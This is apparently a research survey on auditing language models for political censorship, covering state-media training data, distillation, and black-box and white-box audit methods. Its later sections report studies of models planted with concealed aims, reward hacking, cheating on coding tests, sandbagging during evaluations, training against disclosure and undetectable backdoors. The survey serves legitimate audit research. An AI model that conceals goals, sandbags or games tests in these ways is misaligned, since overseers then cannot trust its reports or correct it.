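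The evidence for Qwen2.5 also points to post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains one model to reproduce another's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. Topics sensitive in China stood out in the comparison between Qwen2.5's base and tuned versions, but not in the same comparison for Llama 2. Post-training apparently changed how Qwen2.5 processes these topics, though the measurement can't show whether anyone intended the change.

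### Do differences between countries reveal company policy?

Pan and Xu argue that skewed training text can't fully explain why Chinese models refuse so often, because refusal rates differed much less between languages than between Chinese and American models.

The argument assumes that Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese. Suppose skewed text raises a Chinese model's refusal rate by 20 points in Chinese and 15 points in English, and the company has no policy on refusals. An American model trained without that text is unaffected. The gap between languages is only 5 points, while the gap between the two models in Chinese is 20. Pan and Xu's comparison would count as evidence against the training text being the cause, even though it was the only cause.

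Companies in the two countries may also train on different Chinese text, and government pressure can be the reason. Pan and Xu quote an official report on a 2025 enforcement campaign as saying that BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict rules for collecting web pages. In that case, complying with the government meant changing the data, so company policy and skewed data are not separate explanations. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes the general difficulty that a developer's region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation rules all at once.

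The comparison is still evidence against the simplest explanation, that Chinese text on the open web is enough to cause the refusals, because American developers also train on much of that text.

Pan and Xu also consider timing. ChatGLM, which refused least among the four Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules took effect in August 2023. But even if the release date made no difference, the earliest of four models would have the lowest refusal rate one time in four. ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it refused less, and Pan and Xu do not treat the contrast as proof.

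Comparing a model's answers in simplified and traditional Chinese is a more precise test. Ahmed and Knockel found that Western models avoided banned topics only in simplified characters, as the pretraining explanation predicts. They warn in Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (2025) that models trained on censored text are more likely to align with the state. If a Chinese model refused equally often in both scripts, that would suggest post-training was the cause, although a refusal learned from simplified text could also carry over to traditional.

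### What happens when a model trains on state media?

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues directly tested whether state media changes a model's answers. Osmonbekov reported on this research in *Fortune* on August 13, 2026.

The researchers first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text used to train models. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, these matched either scripted news articles or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the subjects that matter most to a political audit.

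The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on state-scripted news. They chose this model because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said that it was, but after 64,000 documents the retrained model described China as democratic.

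The effect carried over to other languages, which weakens Pan and Xu's argument. But it was largest in languages with similar writing systems, so the example above, where English gets three quarters of the effect, may give the objection too much weight.

The experiment shows that training on state media can produce narrative steering even if nobody labels a topic as forbidden. It does not show how much of the steering in commercial models comes from such training, because the extra training consisted of state articles, which are a small part of a normal training collection. The researchers also measured how favourable the answers were, not which facts were missing.

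Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for indirect signs. The models correctly completed distinctive state-media phrases 3% to 10% of the time when given the first half, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. Waight and colleagues also asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In a separate check, nine people who did not know which language each answer came from judged the Chinese one more favourable 75.3% of the time.

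OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to flatter Beijing only in Chinese, so skewed training text is a more plausible explanation than company policy. In a comparison across 37 countries, answers in a country's main language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free, which fits this explanation. That result is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge in Good Authority, a political science publication, that none of their studies could prove the claim alone. Osmonbekov notes that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

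The pretraining explanation also predicts that the worst-affected languages will be those with the most state media in their web data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compares web data with 118 million state media articles and finds that state media supplies up to 17.8% of the data in Uyghur. If pretraining text is the main cause, even models from outside China should lean towards official accounts when answering in Uyghur.

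### Can a model inherit another model's omissions?

In August 2026, Staunstrup reported that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit its censorship. The article relied on a Semafor report about work by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, but CTGT had found that its model did not inherit the censorship.

CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, gave the details in a forum post (cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*). The company trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It tested DeepSeek and the GPT-OSS models on 152 matched pairs, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the 1930s. Four judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores differed by 45.45 points between Chinese and other topics. The gap for each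 GPT-OSS model CTGT trained was within one point of the gap for the original GPT-OSS.

The financial answers contained nothing sensitive about China, so this tested whether censorship can pass through unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect, in which a model learned to prefer owls from number sequences written by a model that preferred owls. But as Gorlla acknowledges, research on this effect predicts no transfer when the teacher and student start from different weights, as DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do. The training set was also small, with 220 prompts according to a commenter quoting CTGT's write-up.

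The result therefore says little about what happens when the copied answers include censored ones. Other evidence suggests that this matters a great deal.

| Student model | Teacher | Censored answers in the training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGT's GPT-OSS models | DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | No measurable inheritance |
| DeepSeek's six distilled models | DeepSeek-R1 | Unknown, probably very few | Censored 0.15% to 0.30% of 10,030 prompts |
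| Naseh and colleagues' Qwen-2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 30, added to 1,000 ordinary examples | Censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan |

When Naseh and colleagues added only ten censored answers, the model censored its answers to 82% of the Taiwan questions. When they replaced all ten with the same stock refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to learn.

Casademunt and colleagues compared false statements instead of stock replies, and found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 made false statements significantly less often than R1 did. They suggest this may be because the underlying Llama model was uncensored. Training on R1's answers would then have added reasoning skills without replacing what Llama had already learned to say about China.

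Alternatively, DeepSeek's training examples may have contained very few censored answers. This would explain why its Qwen-based students censored almost as rarely as its Llama-based ones, even though Qwen is itself a Chinese model. But the two studies measured different failures, and both explanations could be true. To distinguish between them, an auditor could measure false statements in Qwen-based and Llama-based students trained on the same examples.

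When a model copies an omission from another model, its outputs sometimes reveal the source. One distilled model identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning before refusing a question about Tiananmen Square. Shared official phrases are weaker evidence of copying, because two models could have learned them separately from state media.

### When safety training spreads too far

Some refusals by American models look like political censorship but probably have another cause. Osmonbekov reports that in the Oversight Board's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Cambodia's king and four of five for Thailand's. In nearly all these cases, its reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. One refusal by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick included the claim that criticism of government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in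 China.

Google and Meta have little reason to protect these leaders. More likely, the models learned to avoid legal trouble and applied that caution to users in other countries. The reason a model gives for refusing is not always the actual cause, but the example shows that refusing to criticise Xi does not by itself establish political loyalty. Safety training that generalised too broadly could also explain the refusals by Llama 3.1 that Yadav and colleagues attribute to "censorship policies".

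Changing only the country in a request can help distinguish political targeting from general caution. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* compared otherwise identical requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China, so general caution about political activity can't fully explain their refusals.

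But caution about local laws could also produce this pattern, since organising a protest is riskier in China than in a democracy. Adding Thailand and Saudi Arabia to the comparison would help separate the two explanations. A model that refuses equally for all three countries is probably responding to legal risk, while one that refuses only for China is more likely to have learned something specific to Chinese politics. Neither result would show whether the model learned to refuse from web text or from post-training, and the study makes no claim about that.

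### Why intention is so hard to establish

An auditor can confirm a behaviour by repeating a controlled test, and can sometimes identify the kind of training that produced it. For example, R1 usually leaves its reasoning empty when it censors. Naseh and colleagues reproduced this by training another model on R1's censored answers. As they added more of these answers, the model also began skipping its reasoning on unrelated science questions. R1 therefore probably learned its stock answers from post-training examples that had no reasoning.

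This still doesn't show why those examples were there. DeepSeek's staff may have written them to censor the model, or an older censored model may have generated them and nobody removed them. Human raters can also introduce an omission without being told to, for example by marking down answers they think could cause trouble.

Even when a developer intends to censor one topic, it may not have intended a particular refusal. Naseh and colleagues trained their model to censor discussion of Taiwan, and the censorship spread to other topics. DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about the Great Wall could be a similar side effect.

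Laws and official reports provide evidence about motive that no test of the model can. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that Chinese regulators audited models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. This makes deliberate training likely for models offered to the Chinese public, but it does not show that a company chose to suppress any particular fact. The auditor should therefore describe the legal pressure separately from the test results.

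### Which disclosures would identify the cause?

The base model is the most useful thing a developer can release without revealing training data. If it readily produces the missing facts, the pretraining text contained them. Alibaba published the base model for Qwen3-8B, and Sanchez's probability test suggests that this model had learned basic facts about 1989. Copies of the weights from each later stage of training would show when the model stopped producing those facts.

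The post-training examples would help separate the remaining causes. An auditor could search them for the omitted topic, as anyone can with Tulu-3's public safety data. Refusals about Tiananmen would point to direct training, while refusals only about weapons and violence would suggest that the model had extended its safety training to Tiananmen. To detect copying, the auditor would also need to know which model wrote each example.

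For pretraining, the developer could publish its filtering rules or let auditors search the text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that the developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data and explains why. If that model shows little knowledge of an official Russian account, an auditor can cite the filtering as a possible cause and the developers' stated reason for it.

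Finding a suspicious example in the data does not prove that it caused the omission. The strongest test is to repeat the post-training without the suspected examples and see whether the missing facts return. This requires the base model, the examples and the training settings, but takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

Evidence that an omission was intentional would have to come from documents, such as instructions to annotators or lists of questions that a model must refuse. Staunstrup cites a 2024 Axios report that Chinese authorities require companies to prepare a list of 5,000 to 10,000 such questions. If a company's list included the omitted topic, that would be good evidence that the company meant the model to avoid it.

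## What can each kind of access miss?

Developers rarely publish the training examples or instructions that would explain an omission, so auditors have to rely on the model itself. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor gains by examining the model's weights and activations as well as its answers.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues in detail for white-box audits. It points out that an auditor can test only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists by finding a single bad answer, but they can't prove that there isn't one.

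They argue that white-box methods can help fill this gap. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's politics. This argument is hard to apply to omissions, because any capable model's activations will differ between a question about Tiananmen and one about Berlin. Frank's probes separated sensitive prompts from controls even in models that answered most of them accurately.

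Black-box tests measure what users will actually get, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

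Anyone with the hardware can do a white-box audit of an open-weight model. But the auditor still lacks "outside-the-box" access, Casper and colleagues' term for access to information such as the training data, the documentation and the developer's test results.

The weights are useful even to an auditor who never reads activations. Dropping the chat template, which worked well on Qwen3, requires control over the exact text the model receives, and many hosted services don't allow that. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a service that offers it. The evidence that having the weights helps auditors is much stronger than the evidence that reading activations does.

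### Audits with a known answer

To compare tools, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders helped, but they were only one of several techniques (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026), so the exercise doesn't show how much they added.

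AuditBench measures how much each tool helps. With the best one, a second model wrote varied text openings, and the audited model continued them without a chat template. This raised the success rate of Sheshadri and colleagues' agent from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 58.0%, without using activations.

The researchers also tested five white-box tools. Two steered the model, and a third was a sparse autoencoder. The other two were the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they already make most likely, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table compares the average success rate with these tools to the rate with ordinary chat.

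| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against disclosure | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| From conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| From documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

An extra tool can lower the agent's success rate by distracting it. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Its overall success rate with the steering tool was only 22.3%.

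Some tools made a large difference for particular behaviours. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 when a second model wrote varied prefills. Another model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the agent discover this.

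The weak results may be partly due to the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder revealed features related to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have investigated those features further.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools reveal anything an auditor couldn't learn by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Some models were also trained to explain their rule truthfully, some were trained to explain it falsely, and the rest weren't trained to explain it. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

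When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measure how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the decision. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. A censored model resembles the models with false explanations, since an auditor can't trust its account of itself. White-box tools gave only a small gain in such cases, even though they should be most useful there.

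An introspection adapter is a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own learned habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one on hundreds of Llama variants with known planted behaviours. When they applied it to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, more than with any other tool they compared.

The adapter also produces reports of behaviours that a model doesn't have, so each report has to be tested. When Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a replica of Anthropic's model from 2025, it revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but never the aim behind them. It works less well on behaviours that were already in the model when the researchers began building the adapter. For two such behaviours, 8% to 10% of reports were correct, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added later. An auditor of a censored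 chat model would usually face the harder case, because the developer has released no uncensored version to start from.

Human auditors have struggled too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners examined five models, some of which had learned to perform below their ability during tests. This resembles suppression, since the model has an ability it doesn't show. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They missed one that was underperforming and wrongly flagged all three that weren't. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin would get two and a half right on average, though five models are too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

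Black-box tests misled the auditors most. Probes did better but raised false alarms. Training on a single correct example of a task restored the hidden ability in every case, but it sometimes improved honest models as well. Training on other tasks did not restore the ability, although Qwen3 stated many more facts about China after training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. So an auditor who recovers nothing from unrelated training can't conclude that the information is absent.

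### How well do planted behaviours represent real ones?

Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the methods so that each habit appeared about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had mixed it into the developer's original post-training data, which is probably closer to how a company would introduce an omission. For models that had copied the habit from another model's answers, the rate was 16.3%.

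The best results also generally required a reference model. An auditor can compare Qwen3-8B with its base version, but the differences include everything post-training changed, not just the censorship.

Planted behaviours can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some test models had lost much of their general ability. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a different method, which largely repaired the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most, so the original benchmark may have understated the lens's value.

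In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes and oddities from models' answers to real users, rather than planting behaviours. They then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

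An agent had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, did not improve its predictions. The result was the same with Claude Opus 4.8 and with models from two other companies, so a weak agent is an unlikely explanation. But the agent could read activations and not change them, so the experiment didn't test ablation or steering. Predicting the effect of an edit is also a different task from recovering a missing fact.

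The most direct evidence comes from real censorship. On Qwen3-32B, few-shot prompting recovered as many facts as removing the refusal direction, though on the smaller Qwen3 model fine-tuning worked better than any change to the prompt. Casademunt and colleagues also found that probes detected false answers about as accurately as asking the model to judge them, with less computation. White-box methods can therefore help, but an auditor who starts with them may do a lot of work to learn what a few well-chosen prompts would have shown.

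### What do black-box tests miss?

A test can't reveal an omission on a topic that the auditor never raises. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics may not help, as Rager and colleagues found with DeepSeek-R1-70B.

The auditor may also choose the right topic but leave out the detail that triggers the behaviour. CrowdStrike's tests of code written by DeepSeek-R1 would have found nothing unusual if the system prompts had never mentioned Tibet or Falun Gong. If a trigger appears in one in 10,000 ordinary prompts, an auditor who sends 1,000 of them has about a 10% chance of including it, and would need to send about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Deliberately varying the prompts is much more efficient, but only if the auditor varies the right detail.

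A black-box audit can also correctly describe a different copy of the model from the one in question, as Perplexity's test of its retrained R1 did. A white-box audit of downloaded weights has the same limitation. Statistical tests can detect many differences between a local copy and a hosted one, but the provider may replace the hosted model after the audit.

### What do white-box tests miss?

If a model never learned about an event, its weights contain no account of it for an auditor to recover. A probe may still detect which questions are about the event, and the auditor could mistake this for evidence that the weights contain the answer.

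Testing components one at a time can miss a behaviour that depends on many of them, as refusal did in Frank's tests of Phi-4-mini. Someone who tested each attention head separately might conclude that none mattered. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to find, because they become entangled with everything the model learns later.

Model size is a more practical obstacle. Casademunt and colleagues limited their work on activations to models that fit on one graphics processor. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-32B needs about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs at least nine such processors even at one byte per parameter. The researchers therefore tested R1 and two other large models only by changing the prompt.

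A smaller related model takes less compute to study, but R1's distilled models censored much less than R1 in most tests. A quantised copy saves memory but may behave differently from the original. Some tools have to be built separately for each model. Zhong and colleagues chose Gemma-2-2B partly because other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders for it.

### Behaviours designed to escape an audit

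Once an audit method is public, a developer can train a model to pass it. AuditBench gives some idea of how much this could reduce detection. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on these models. All the models were artificial, so the results don't show that any company trains against audits. An auditor can make it harder to train a model to pass by keeping some questions private, but critics then can't check those questions.

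Theoretical results set a stricter limit on what an auditor can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors in classifiers, such as a program that approves or rejects loans. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when someone makes a particular secret change to the input. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. For certain simple networks, it proves that even an auditor with all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether there is a backdoor.

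Those white-box proofs covered networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a related result for a restricted class of deeper networks. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell their backdoored networks from honest ones, because the two are statistically so similar. They mention earlier work extending undetectable backdoors to language models, but call it far from practical.

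These proofs rule out an efficient test that could certify any model as free of hidden behaviours, but they do not rule out detecting ordinary censorship. A model with an undetectable backdoor must behave normally on almost every natural input, but a model that leaves out the killings whenever someone asks about June 1989 fails on a natural input, so asking the question exposes it.

### What does a clean result mean?

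A clean result should reassure an auditor more when the audit is more likely to detect an omission. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden omission, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit detects 58% of hidden omissions, a clean result lowers that probability to 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 1), or about 30%. If it detects only 22%, the probability falls to 0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 1), or about 44%. These detection rates are close to AuditBench's best and worst averages, but its agent had ten guesses per model, so a real audit could do worse.

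An auditor can estimate the detection rate by planting a similar omission in a copy of the model and having colleagues who don't know the topic run the same audit. The copy should still answer ordinary questions normally, since damage to the model could distort the result. The estimate may still be too high, because planted behaviours are often easier to find than ones mixed into full training.

A clean result also applies only to the topics, languages and copy of the model that the auditor tested. The table lists what each method can and can't establish.

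| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference models | Prompts and answers | The model omits facts that comparable models state | Omissions the models share, and untested topics |
| Matched pairs | Prompts and answers | The changed detail affects the answer, if the pair is well matched | Other topics, wordings and triggers |
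| Local and hosted comparison | Weights and the hosted service | The two set-ups behave differently | Small differences and later changes to the service |
| Crawl with prefilling | Control over the start of the reply | The model refuses topics nobody had listed | Topics it can't name, soft omissions and narrative steering |
| Few-shot prompting or no chat template | Prompts, or control over the exact input | The model has the facts, if it states specific ones that weren't in the prompt | Whether the facts are absent or still suppressed |
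| Fine-tuning on unrelated honest answers | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | The model had the facts, if the training data didn't contain them | Whether the facts are absent or still suppressed |
| Linear probe | Activations | The activations distinguish the two kinds of prompt | Information the probe can't read |
| Ablation or steering | Weights and activations | The direction affects the answers | Other directions, and facts lost through damage |
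| Model diffing | Activations of two models | A difference worth testing | Omissions both models share, and features the method missed |
| Introspection adapter | Weights and many variants with planted behaviours | A possible behaviour to test | Behaviours the model doesn't report |
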